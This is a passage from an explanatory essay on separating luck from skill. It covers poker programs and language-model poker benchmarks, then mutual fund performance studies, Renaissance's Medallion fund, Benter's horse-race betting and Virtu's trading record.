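| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 48.6 | 2 | 75 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 14.7 | about 4 | 75 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 5 professionals together | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 25 |
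| Pluribus, 2019 | 1 professional with 5 copies | 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 25 |

The last column compares the losses with those of a player who always folds. In two-player poker, that player loses one and a half big blinds every two hands, or 75 bb/100. At a table of six, the player posts the blinds only once every six hands and loses 25 bb/100. DeepStack's opponents lost about two thirds as much as this player would have, the specialists against Libratus about a fifth, and Ferguson and Elias about an eighth. The humans played far better than someone who always folds, but some of the differences between their play and the programs' still cost them money.

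Strong professionals usually win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), according to Provost and colleagues, and Moravčík and colleagues likewise describe 5 bb/100 as a sizable margin. Professionals earn most of their money from weaker players, whereas Pluribus won 4.8 bb/100 against a table made up entirely of elite professionals.

With the experiment's big blind of $100, Pluribus's edge of 4.8 bb/100 was worth $4.80 per hand. The threefold cut from AIVAT implies that the uncorrected result of one hand has a standard deviation of about $750. Relative to the noise, Pluribus's edge per hand was therefore about a sixth as large as the edge per bet of a bettor who wins 52% of even-money bets.

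After a four-hour day of 720 hands, a player with this edge has about a 57% chance of being ahead. After 10,000 hands the chance is about 74%. This fits Facebook AI's remark that top professionals often lose money over that many hands through bad luck alone. After a working year of 2,000 hours, or 360,000 hands, the chance is above 99.9%, and the expected profit is about $1.7 million, with a standard deviation of $450,000.

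Facebook AI put Pluribus's earnings at about $1,000 an hour if each chip were worth a dollar. At the professionals' pace of 180 hands an hour, a margin of 4.8 bb/100 would earn slightly less, about $860. Both figures depend on finding opponents who will keep playing for such stakes against a program that beats them, and neither allows for the commission that a casino or website would charge. Chance makes it hard to predict who will win on a given day, but it would do little to stop the program from making a fortune over a year if opponents kept playing.

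### What limited the margins

Much of the difference between DeepStack's 48.6 bb/100 and Libratus's 14.7 is due to Libratus's stronger opponents. Margins also narrow as the players improve in matches between programs, as they do in other contests. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, by 6.3 bb/100, less than half its margin over the human specialists. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals by 1.2 and 2.4.

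Libratus's win rate was three times that of Pluribus, but this does not make it three times as skilful, because the number of players also affects win rates. In a two-player match like Libratus's, every chip the human loses goes to the program. Pluribus won its 4.8 bb/100 from five people, so each lost slightly less than 1 bb/100 to it on average. They also won and lost money among themselves, often in hands that Pluribus had folded at the start. With more players at the table, a good player folds more hands and so has fewer decisions per hundred hands in which to gain anything.

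The programs' style of play may have limited their winning margins more than anything else. DeepStack and Libratus were designed to play close to an equilibrium, which often wins less than a strategy built to exploit one opponent. Pluribus used similar methods, but these are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with six players, and Brown and Sandholm's goal was a program that consistently beats humans. Pluribus and DeepStack used fixed strategies. Libratus added responses to the bets that humans favoured, but Brown and Sandholm designed these to work against any opponent. None of the programs looked for the weaknesses of a particular player, such as folding too often to large bets on the last round.

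Tests on other programs show how much such caution can reduce winnings. Moravčík and colleagues used a method called local best response, which uses the exact probabilities of a program's moves to search for a profitable reply. It won at least 402 bb/100 from the 2016 version of Slumbot, a leading program of the time. A later program that plays close to equilibrium beat the 2018 version by 19.4 bb/100. The two versions differ, and a human opponent would not reveal these probabilities or keep playing the same way while losing. Even so, an equilibrium player's margin can evidently be a small fraction of the maximum possible winnings against the same opponent.

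This method found no weakness in DeepStack and lost to it by more than 35 bb/100. DeepStack could still have weaknesses, because the method checks only a limited set of replies.

Nobody has measured how exploitable the best humans are. The professionals had 12 days to look for weaknesses in Pluribus, and Brown and Sandholm take its fairly steady results as a sign that the professionals found none. But the standard error for an average day was about 9 bb/100, so the humans could have improved quite a lot without the daily scores showing it. There is even less evidence about how much a program could learn about the professionals. The matches therefore show roughly how much a program wins from elite humans when it ignores their individual habits. The most any player could win from them may be much higher.

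### Later programs and language models

GTO Wizard AI, which belongs to a company that sells poker training, beat Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands in 2022. Provost and colleagues give the error on that margin as 4.1. GTO stands for "game-theory optimal", the players' term for equilibrium strategy. Slumbot had won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018.

Researchers now use GTO Wizard AI as a standard opponent for testing language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 two-player hands against it. The model received a written account of the hand so far and replied with a move, without a calculator or special training for the test. Li and colleagues later tested newer models and added written guidance from expert players. Both groups used AIVAT.

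| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (bb/100) | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Bets everything on every hand | −380.6 | 4.3 |
| Moves at random | −284.9 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 | 15.0 |
| Always folds | −64.6 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 8.6 |
| Slumbot | −19.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | 2.5 |
| Expert rules without a language model | −13.2 | 1.9 |
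| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | −5.7 | 2.1 |

GPT-4 would have lost less than half as much by folding every hand. OpenAI's models improved from −136 to −16 in two years and nine months, while the randomness of the game stayed the same. Slumbot was built only for poker, but by spring 2026 the best general models were losing slightly less to this opponent than Slumbot had. Newer models have since replaced all the language models in the table.

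Some of the remaining losses came from elementary errors that were not due to chance and that a better model could avoid. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. Li and colleagues cite a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but reasoned as if it had a king and a queen, with no help from the shared cards.

Li and colleagues built PokerSkill to prevent such errors. Ordinary software reads the cards and the betting, and sorts the situation into one of about 60 patterns of play and one of 23 classes of hand. It then gives the model only the advice that applies, along with a short list of reasonable moves to choose from. The advice includes how many rounds of betting each type of hand is worth playing through. A middling pair, for instance, might be worth one or two calls but not three.

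The rules alone, with software always taking the first move on the list, lost 13.2 bb/100, as did GPT-5.5 without the rules. GPT-5.5 with the rules lost 5.7, an improvement of a little over two standard errors. The system does no equilibrium calculations during play, but the experts who wrote its rules had spent years studying the output of programs that do. The score of −5.7 therefore measures how well a language model plays when given that knowledge.

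Li and colleagues call this expert-level poker. Its loss rate is lower than that of the four specialists who played Libratus, but the opponents were different, and no comparable group of professionals has a published score against GTO Wizard AI. A professional's usual profit of 5 bb/100 is not a useful comparison either, because it comes from playing much weaker players. GTO Wizard AI also does not adapt to its opponents. An opponent that did might win far more from the language models than the table suggests, since Provost and colleagues consider these models likely to be highly exploitable.

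Scores on the benchmark have an upper limit near zero. A player with a perfect equilibrium strategy would roughly break even with GTO Wizard AI, which plays close to equilibrium, and could win only from the program's small remaining mistakes. As models approach that limit, their scores will become hard to tell apart, even if some would win much more than others from human opponents.

### Why short tournaments between chatbots prove little

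Public contests between chatbots are usually less precise than these tests. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands of no-limit hold'em at tables of ten. GPT-5.2 came first, only slightly ahead of much cheaper models. If the models shared the seats equally, each played about 11,800 hands. If the noise per hand was the same as in the Pluribus experiment before correction, each model's standard error would be about 7 bb/100.

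Singling out the winner magnifies the effect of luck. Even if all 17 models were equally good, the luckiest would be expected to finish about 12 bb/100 above the average, more than twice a strong professional's usual win rate. The unluckiest would be expected to finish about as far below the average. A viewer who saw only the final standings could easily mistake these gaps for large differences in skill.

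Two-player contests are even noisier. In DeepStack's match, the uncorrected 95% interval for a player who completed 3,000 hands was at least ±57.5 bb/100. With the same noise per hand, the interval for a 1,000-hand match would be about ±100 bb/100. The gap between GPT-5.5 and a player who always folds is about 51 bb/100, so a match of that length might not show which was better.

AIVAT helps less when every player is a chatbot. It works well against GTO Wizard AI because that program can report how likely it is to make each move with every possible hand. Most chatbots only name a move, so analysts can correct for the luck of the cards but not for the players' choices, as with humans. Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues avoid part of this problem in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* by asking language models to write poker programs, which then play a six-player tournament several times. These programs can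 play many hands at almost no cost, but the result measures skill at writing a poker player more than skill at poker.

Even the careful tests cannot rank the leading models. GPT-5.5 scored 2.8 bb/100 better than GPT-5.3, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.9. For a difference of that size to equal two standard errors, each model would need to play about 39,000 hands. At about 30 cents a hand for GPT-5.5 and 21 cents for GPT-5.3, the comparison would cost roughly $20,000 with AIVAT and about nine times as much without it.

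## What the records of investment funds show

Mutual funds, which pool the savings of many investors, publish their returns, so their records cover thousands of professionals over several decades. Researchers can't correct these returns for luck as AIVAT corrects poker scores, because the odds of a price movement, unlike those of a card, are unknown. Instead, they estimate how widely luck alone would have spread the results, and they disagree about how much of the actual spread reflects skill.

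### How many funds beat the index

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500 index of large American companies, has compared active funds with its indices since 2002 in a series called SPIVA. The newest American edition, *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026), reports that 67% of active funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026. The share was 79% in 2025. It was 86% over the ten years to the end of 2025 (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*). S&P's figure for 20 years is 93%, according to *Most stock-picking pros underperformed in 2025's market rollercoaster* (Ro, 2026).

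The square-root law helps explain why the share of funds that trail the index tends to rise over longer periods. Suppose a typical fund falls short of the index by an average of 1% a year, with a standard deviation of 6%. It then trails in about 57% of single years but in about 77% of 20-year periods.

Fund closures also raise the share of funds counted as trailing the index. Edwards, in *SPIVA By the Numbers*, explains that S&P starts with every active fund on sale at the beginning of a period and counts each one as having trailed unless it survived and beat the index. Funds that closed or merged therefore count as having trailed. Swedroe, in *Active Management's Persistent Failure*, reports that only 47.3% of American stock funds survived the 20 years to 2025 and that 95.0% trailed by S&P's count. The 5.0% that beat the index were about 11% of the survivors, so most survivors trailed too.

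Fees explain little of this underperformance among stock funds. Adding them back lowers the proportion of large-company funds that trailed over ten years only from 86% to 78%, though the 78% is based on fewer funds because S&P lacked the necessary data for some. Fees matter more for bond funds. Ganti and colleagues found that 73% of them trailed after fees but only 38% before fees.

By Sharpe's arithmetic, the average actively managed dollar must match the market before costs. Yet 78% of funds trailed even before fees, partly because S&P counts a small fund as much as a huge one. In 2025, 82.5% of large-cap core funds, which hold a broad mix of large companies, trailed the S&P 500's return of 17.9%. But Ganti (2026) reports in *Measuring the Managers* that the average dollar in these funds earned 19.7%, while the average fund earned 14.3%. The share of funds that win is therefore a poor guide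 to how much money they win, as it is for players in tournament poker.

S&P has a commercial interest in these comparisons because it earns fees from funds that track its indices. But Morningstar (2026), which compares active funds with real passive funds instead of a cost-free index, also found that most active managers trail their passive rivals. Among funds that buy large, fast-growing American companies, fewer than 1% of active managers beat those rivals over 20 years, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026).

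### Whether winners repeat

If skill explains a fund's success, the success should tend to persist. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, followed the 164 large-company funds that ranked in the top quarter in 2021. None of them stayed there in each of the next four years. This is only weak evidence against skill, because chance alone would leave an average of 0.4% (0.25⁴), or less than one fund out of 164.

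The scorecard's test of the top half is more informative. Of 334 funds in the top half in 2021, 4.5% (15 funds) stayed there through 2025, compared with 6.25% (21 funds) expected by chance. That gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, even assuming the funds' results were independent. Over a shorter period, funds stayed near the top more often than chance would predict. Of those in the top quarter in 2023, 29% stayed there for two more years, compared with an expected 6.25%.

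Investment style may explain more of these patterns than either luck or skill. Of the 160 large-company funds in the bottom quarter for the three years to 2022, 49% rose to the top quarter in the following three years, while only 6% of the funds in the top quarter stayed there. If results depended only on luck, the two groups would have had about the same chance of finishing in the top quarter, and lasting skill would have given the earlier winners a better chance. The reversal most likely happened because many funds held the same kinds of shares, which did badly in the first period and well in the second.

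A fairer test therefore compares each fund with a passive portfolio of the same style. The difference between their returns is the fund's excess return. It still includes luck, because a manager's choices may have turned out well by chance.

### How long one record has to be

Suppose a manager truly beats a suitable benchmark by 2% a year, and the excess return has a standard deviation of 6% from year to year. Cochrane, in notes on mutual-fund research, applies the square-root law to such records, with years as the trials. For the manager's edge to equal two standard errors after T years,

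2 = 2 × 6/√T,

which gives √T = 6 and T = 36 years. That is about the length of a whole career, and the calculation assumes that the manager's skill never changes and that the years are independent.

Even after 36 years, only half of such managers would have a record two or more standard errors above zero, because luck is as likely to lower the measured average as to raise it. Among 3,000 managers with no edge, about 70 would pass this test by luck. Requiring four standard errors would cut the expected number of lucky passes to about 0.1, but the skilled manager would then need 144 years to have the same even chance of passing.

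The edge is valuable long before anyone can prove it exists. The manager has about a 63% chance of beating the benchmark in any one year, and an extra 2% a year, compounded for 36 years, leaves an investor with about twice as much money as the benchmark would.

The wait also falls steeply as the edge grows. The number of years needed to reach two standard errors is 4 divided by the square of the information ratio. This manager's ratio of one third gives 36 years, while a ratio of 1 gives four years and a ratio of 2 gives one. A forecaster far better than ordinary fund managers could therefore stand out quickly, provided the advantage was large compared with the risk.

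### What luck alone would produce

Because single records are too short, researchers examine thousands together. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied 3,156 active American share funds using monthly returns from January 1984 to September 2006. They began by fitting an equation to each fund's returns:

R − R_f = a + b(R_M − R_f) + s·SMB + h·HML + e.

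Here R is the fund's monthly return, R_f is the return on safe Treasury bills and R_M is the return on the whole share market. SMB is the return on small companies minus the return on big ones. HML is the return on companies whose shares are cheap relative to their accounting value, minus the return on expensive ones. The slopes b, s and h describe the fund's style, and e is the unexplained part of the month's return. The intercept a is the measured excess return. Dividing a by its standard error gives a t-statistic, which makes long and short records easier to compare.

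Fama and French then removed each fund's measured excess return. If a fund had beaten its benchmark by 0.2% a month, they subtracted 0.2% from every month. This produced an imaginary fund with the same ups and downs as the real one but a true excess return of zero.

To see how such funds would perform by luck alone, they drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the data, so some months appeared several times and others not at all. They used the same months for every fund, which preserved the tendency of funds to do well or badly at the same time. They then measured every fund's excess return again, which could now come only from luck, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times.

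The last step was to compare the real funds with the simulated ones at the same rank. The table gives t-statistics, with the best funds at the bottom.

| Rank | Luck alone (average) | Real funds after fees | Real funds before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
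| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, the real funds did worse at almost every rank than simulated funds whose managers all had just enough skill to earn back their costs, so that their results differed only by luck. Only about the top 3% of real funds matched their simulated counterparts. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample, and their managers must have looked highly skilled, but the fund at that rank did even better in about 92% of the simulations.

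Before fees, the best and worst results were more extreme than luck could easily explain, so some managers had real skill and others made choices that lowered their returns. To estimate how much true ability varied, Fama and French repeated the simulations after giving each fund a true excess return drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. A standard deviation of about 1.25% a year matched the real results best. About one manager in six would then have a true excess return above 1.25% a year before fees, and about one in 40 would have one above 2.5%.

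The average standard error of a fund's measured excess return was 3.4% a year, almost three times the estimated spread of ability. The variance method used for league tables gives a rough estimate that true differences between managers account for about 12% of the variance in measured excess returns, compared with 78% of the variance in a baseball season's win rates. A fund that appears to beat its benchmark by 5% a year before fees would have a true edge of about 0.6% on average.

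An earlier study by Kosowski and colleagues (2006), using a similar method, found more skill among 1,788 American funds from 1975 to 2002. As Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) describe it, luck alone should have given nine of the funds an excess return of 10% a year over five years, but 29 achieved it.

Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on artificial data in which they knew which funds were skilled. Fama and French had included funds with as few as eight months of returns. When the random draw left such a fund with even fewer months, it could show a very large t-statistic by chance. This exaggerated the effect of luck and hid real skill. Kosowski and colleagues had resampled each fund separately, and their test often found skill when there was none. After correcting the Fama-French method, Harvey and Liu concluded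 that the evidence for funds that beat the market after fees lies between the two earlier results.

### Estimating how many managers are skilled

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, tried to count skilled managers directly. For each fund they calculated a p-value, the probability that luck would produce an excess return at least as far from zero as the fund's if its true excess return were zero. These p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 for funds with no true excess return, but cluster near 0 for funds with a large one, positive or negative.

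Suppose that 375 out of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.5. If none of these funds has a true excess return, there should be another 375 such funds with p-values below 0.5, for a total of 750. At a 10% significance level, about 75 of the 750 will look significantly good or bad by chance, and about 37 of those will look good. If 56 of the 1,000 funds look significantly good, subtracting the 37 lucky ones leaves about 19 with real skill.

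Barras and colleagues applied this method to 2,076 American share funds from 1975 to 2006. They estimated that, after fees, 75.4% of the funds had no excess return, 24.0% had a negative one and 0.6% had a positive one. The 0.6% was too small to distinguish statistically from zero. Before fees, the estimated proportion with a positive excess return was 9.6%.

They also found signs that skill could be real but temporary. The estimated share of skilled funds after fees fell from 14.4% in early 1990 to 0.6% in late 2006. Among the funds that attracted the most new money, 18% were skilled in the five years up to the inflow, but only 2.4% in the five years after it. A portfolio of funds chosen each year with their method earned an excess return of 1.45% a year from 1980 to 2006. Because they chose the funds using earlier returns, this is better evidence of skill than a list of past winners.

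The estimate of how many managers have no edge is much less reliable. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, point out that a fund with a modest edge and a noisy record can easily have a p-value above 0.5, in which case the method counts it as having no edge. In their simulations, the method misclassified 65% of funds whose true excess return was plus or minus 2% a year, and 90% of those at plus or minus 1%. Even 200 years of data might not be enough for accurate estimates.

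Adding more funds does not solve the problem. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou compare this to estimating people's average weight with a biased scale, where weighing more people does not reduce the bias. They also found that the original estimates contradict each other. Fees average about 1% a year, so if 75% of funds have no excess return after fees, at least 75% should have a positive excess return before fees. The method found that only about 10% did. Its finding that skilled funds are very rare may therefore mostly reflect how hard skill is to detect.

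### Skill measured in dollars

Berk and van Binsbergen (2015) measure a manager's skill by the dollars the manager extracts from the market, calculated as the fund's excess return before fees multiplied by its size. They argue that excess return alone is the wrong measure because it ignores how much money the manager runs. Using the dollar measure, they found that skill was substantial and that differences between managers persisted for years.

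A $5 billion fund that beat its benchmark by 1% a year before fees and charged a 1% fee would earn its investors no excess return. Its manager would still extract $50 million a year from other traders, all of which would go to the fee. A $20 million fund that beat its benchmark by 4% before fees and charged the same 1% would earn its investors an excess return of 3% a year, but its manager would extract only $0.8 million.

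Berk and Green's theory predicts that all active funds, like the first fund, will earn an excess return of zero after fees. Fama and French object that, in their data, investors in active funds as a group lost about 0.8% a year. Many investors evidently stay in funds that charge more than their managers' skill is worth. The objection is weaker against the dollar measure, which can show that a manager extracts money from the market even if investors overpay for the service.

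Fama and French also estimated that active funds as a group earned an excess return of 0.13% a year before fees, with a standard error of about 0.33%. The average fund held $648 million, so this amounts to roughly $0.8 million a year per fund, with a standard error of about $2.1 million. These results are consistent with an average gain of zero, but also with a gain of several million dollars a year per fund, which would still be a small percentage of the fund's assets.

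Measuring skill in dollars does not remove the noise, however. If the $5 billion fund's excess return has a standard deviation of 6% a year, then after 20 years the estimate of $50 million a year has a standard error of about $67 million. That estimate would take 144 years to be two standard errors above zero. The dollar measure is more useful for defining skill than for identifying a particular skilled manager.

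### Forecasters missing from the records

These studies cover funds that are open to the public and run largely by human managers. Some of the best traders have good reasons not to run such a fund. If a strategy works only with a limited amount of money, its owners can earn more by using their own money than by sharing the profit with outside investors. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, for example, is closed to the public and does not appear in mutual-fund data. Fama and French's estimate of the spread of ability may therefore be too narrow for professional traders as a whole.

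Public funds also work under restrictions that a better forecaster might avoid. They usually hold shares in many companies, stay close to an advertised style and must let investors withdraw money every day. Someone who could predict prices over the next few seconds would have little use for such a fund, since its investors buy and sell at one price a day.

Some of the noise in a fund's returns may also be predictable. In the 36-year example, the standard deviation of 6% includes every price movement that the manager failed to foresee. A better forecaster might foresee some of these movements and profit from them, which would raise the average return and might also lower the risk. Fund records contain only the combined result, so we cannot tell from them how much of the noise is predictable.

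## Trading firms that beat the market for decades

Jim Simons, a mathematician and former code-breaker for the US government, founded the trading firm Renaissance Technologies in 1982. Its Medallion fund, which started in 1988 and which the mutual-fund studies don't include, probably has the best long record of any investment fund. The finance professor Bradford Cornell examined that record in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2019). According to a summary of the paper by the research website CXO Advisory, $100 invested at the start would have grown to $398.7 million before fees by the end of 2018, a compound return of 63.3% a year.

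### Where the figures come from

Renaissance does not publish Medallion's returns. Cornell relied on yearly figures that became public in Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), as Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* explains. The figures show no losing year before fees in 31 years.

Newer reports add little. Fortune's 2024 obituary of Simons put Medallion's return at more than four times that of the S&P 500. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (2026) gives compound returns since 1988 of 66.1% a year before fees and 39.9% after. But 66.1% is also Cornell's simple average of the yearly returns up to 2018, so the article probably repeats an old average and calls it a compound rate. The difference matters over 31 years, because compounding at 66.1% would have turned $100 into about $680 million.

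Fees matter far more. Cornell's average return after fees is 39.2%, with a standard deviation of 20.3%. Those figures imply a compound return of about 38%, which would have turned $100 into roughly $2 million. Cornell focused on returns before fees because they measure what the manager added, and in Medallion's case the people who collected the fees also owned much of the fund.

### Whether luck could explain the record

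Most funds have better than even odds of making money in a given year. American shares rise in roughly three years out of four, so an ordinary share fund needs no skill to make money in most years. The chance of 31 heads in a row, about 5 in 10 billion, therefore exaggerates how unlikely Medallion's 31 winning years in a row would be without skill.

| Chance of a gain in one year | Chance of 31 gains in a row | Expected number among 10,000 funds |
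|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 in 10 billion | 0.000005 |
| 70% | 1 in 63,000 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1 in 7,500 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

The streak alone is therefore only moderate evidence of skill. Some strategies also produce long streaks by earning small gains in most years while risking a rare, enormous loss, as an insurer does.

The size of the returns is much harder to explain by luck. Medallion's returns before fees averaged 66.1% a year over 31 years, with a standard deviation of 31.7%. The standard error of that average is 5.7 percentage points, so the average is more than 11 standard errors above zero. Among 10,000 funds with equally variable returns and no edge, the luckiest would be expected to average about 22% a year, or about four standard errors above zero. A fund with Medallion's average and standard deviation would have a better than even chance of 31 winning years in a row,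 so the streak adds little evidence beyond those two figures.

The record also doesn't look like a reward for taking ordinary market risk. PWL Capital (2020), a Canadian investment firm, reports Cornell's finding that Medallion's returns were negatively related to the market's. No plausible normal return is anywhere near 60% a year, so it makes little difference here that measuring an excess return requires assuming a normal one, which is known as the joint-hypothesis problem.

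Medallion's returns are unlikely to have been invented like Bernard Madoff's. Madoff kept needing new money from outsiders, while Medallion paid its outside investors back. Its profits also led to a long tax dispute, in which Renaissance executives agreed in 2021 to pay as much as $7 billion. Zuckerman's figure for any single year may be wrong, but luck could explain the average only if the figures for most years were enormously wrong.

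### Small edges, many bets and borrowed money

Outsiders know the fund's methods only in outline, because secrecy agreements bind its staff. It is thought to make a very large number of short-lived bets on patterns in prices, each with a barely better than even chance of paying off. The best-known figure comes from Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, who said, "We're right 50.75 percent of the time". *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) cites page 272 of Zuckerman's book for the quotation. Mercer made the remark in conversation and did not define what counted as being right.

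Grinold's rule can be used to check whether the remark fits the returns. An even-money bet that wins 50.75% of the time earns an average of 1.5 cents per dollar staked. About 19,000 independent bets a year, or about 77 per trading day, each staking 0.23% of the fund, would give an average return of 66% and a standard deviation of 32%, almost exactly what Cornell reports. The real number of bets must be much larger, because bets on related securities are correlated and so count for less than independent ones.

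The same calculation shows why borrowing and trading costs matter so much. Suppose each bet is a position in a share that will rise or fall by 1% before the fund sells it. To gain or lose 0.23% of its capital, the fund has to take a position worth 23% of that capital, and 77 such positions add up to nearly 18 times its capital. Splitting them into smaller bets does not change the total. The average profit is only 1.5 cents on each $100 position, so trading costs of the same size would eliminate the profit behind the best record in finance.

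Medallion had access to unusual amounts of credit, which can multiply the profit from a trading edge but can't create the edge. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2014 that two banks had sold Renaissance options that let it hold up to $20 of trading positions for each dollar of its own money, when the ordinary limit was about $2.

### Why the $398.7 million was never on offer

An investment of $1 million in Medallion in 1988, compounding at 63.3% a year, would have grown to about $4 trillion by 2018. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry* puts the fund's total trading profits since 1988 at $100 billion, one fortieth of that sum, and most of those profits went to employees. The $398.7 million figure correctly expresses a series of yearly returns, but nobody could have earned such returns on a fortune that kept growing.

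A trading strategy is limited by its capacity, the amount of money it can use before its own trades remove its profit. If a fund expects to make 1.5 cents per $100, pushing the price up by that much when it buys would wipe out the gain. Renaissance closed its Medallion fund to outsiders (in 1993 or 2003, depending on the source) and apparently makes large payouts each year to keep the fund's size constant, according to *Renaissance* on the investment blog 7 Circles.

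Paying out profits greatly slows the growth of the owners' wealth. If a $10 billion fund earns 66% a year and pays out the whole $6.6 billion each year, and its owners invest that money elsewhere at 8%, they will have about $106 billion after ten years, a compound return of 27% a year. If the fund could have reinvested its profits at 66%, they would have had about $1.6 trillion.

Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, object to the 63.3% figure on these grounds. They instead estimate growth from the fund's size and trading profits, and conclude that the compound return was probably below 35%. Cornell's figure is closer to a measure of skill because it describes how well the fund used each dollar it held. Guo and Liu's is a better guide to how rich that skill could make the fund's owners.

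Medallion's gains came from other traders' losses, as in Sharpe's arithmetic. Over 31 years, $100 billion is about $3 billion a year. In markets worth tens of trillions, other traders could lose that much without noticing.

### The same firm with more money

Renaissance also runs funds for outside investors, and these have done much worse. They share Medallion's management and can draw on the same kind of expertise, so they offer a rough comparison. In 2016, Renaissance Institutional Equities gained 21.5% after fees and Institutional Diversified Alpha gained 10.7%. Medallion made 25% after higher fees, in a year that Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) calls relatively slow for it.

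The difference was starker in 2020, when the pandemic caused share prices to crash. InvestingLive's *Not even the greatest hedge fund in history dodged the rout* (2020) reports that the two outside funds fell by 17% and 13% in March alone. Medallion, then a $10 billion fund, was up 24% for the year by that April, according to the headline of HFR's *Renaissances $10 Billion Medallion Fund Gains 24% Year to Date*. In 2025 Renaissance trailed other quantitative managers such as AQR and Man Group for at least part of the year, according to InvestmentNews. This year has been better, with Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* giving returns of 12.3% and 22.4% for the first ten months of 2026. Those are good returns, though ordinary by Medallion's standards.

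Medallion and Renaissance's equities fund differ in their aims and in what they trade, so comparing them isn't a controlled experiment. WhaleWisdom's *Renaissance Technologies LLC* says the equities fund aims to beat the S&P 500 over the long term, after allowing for risk, while moving by at most 0.4% for each 1% move in the market. Medallion has no such target and trades futures and other derivatives as well as shares. Renaissance may also keep its best ideas for Medallion, which its staff own.

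Still, Renaissance could have charged outsiders very high fees to invest in Medallion. Instead, it returned their money and offered them something else, which makes sense if more money would have lowered Medallion's returns. The best-performing group of forecasters in finance therefore seems to have been limited by how many sufficiently large profitable trades it could find.

### Horse racing and the size of the pool

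Outsiders can calculate how much a large bet moves the price in a betting pool, but they can only guess in share trading. Bill Benter, an American who had counted cards at blackjack, started betting on horse races in Hong Kong in the 1980s. In a 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek profile, Kit Chellel put the winnings of Benter's operation at close to $1 billion.

Benter described the method himself in a 1994 report. A statistical model estimated each horse's chance of winning from facts such as its past performances, and he then combined the estimate with the public's betting odds. If the model gives horse i a probability fᵢ and the odds imply πᵢ, the combined probability is

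cᵢ = fᵢ^α πᵢ^β / Σⱼ fⱼ^α πⱼ^β,

where the sum runs over all the horses in the race, and α and β are weights fitted to past results. The second step is important because the public knows things that the model doesn't. When the model gives a horse a 20% chance and the odds imply 10%, the truth usually lies somewhere between. A bettor who trusted the model alone would overrate the edge and stake too much.

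Hong Kong uses pool betting, in which the track keeps a share of all the money staked and divides the rest among the winners. Suppose a race has a pool of $1 million, the track keeps 17.5%, and the public has staked $100,000 on a horse. Each winning dollar then pays $8.25. If the horse's true chance of winning is 15%, a very small bet returns about $1.24 per dollar on average, but a larger bet lowers its own payout.

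| Bet | Payout per dollar if the horse wins | Average gain per dollar | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $8.18 | 23 cents | $226 |
| $5,000 | $7.90 | 18 cents | $922 |
| $12,700 | $7.41 | 11 cents | $1,422 |
| $27,100 | $6.67 | 0 | 0 |

The bettor can make at most about $1,400 on average from this race, even with unlimited money. The limit would be ten times as high in a pool ten times as large, which is one reason to bet in Hong Kong, where the pools are among the largest in the world.

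Better forecasting also raises the limit. If the bettor could find a horse with the same odds and a true chance of 20%, the best bet would be about $33,000 and the average profit about $9,300. The edge on a very small bet would be less than three times as large, but the maximum average profit would be more than six times as large, because a bigger edge stays profitable at larger bets. Capacity therefore depends partly on skill, as in Berk and Green's model of mutual funds.

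### Virtu's one losing day

Virtu Financial, a high-speed trading firm in New York, published more detail than Renaissance has because it wanted to sell shares to the public. Its first filing, in March 2014, reported one losing day in the 1,238 trading days from 2009 to 2013. Virtu Financial's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014), an amended version from April, extended the count to 1,278 days, still with only one loss. That day, the firm missed a special dividend on a stock, which threw off its model and cost it at least a million dollars, according to the Bloomberg article *Virtu Never Loses (Well, Almost Never)*.

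Yet in the first quarter of 2014, 49.6% of the roughly 3.2 million trades Virtu made each day were unprofitable. Virtu is a market maker, a firm that offers all day to buy a security at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. It earns the small difference between the two prices and tries to offset any remaining position, so that its profit doesn't depend on which way the market moves.

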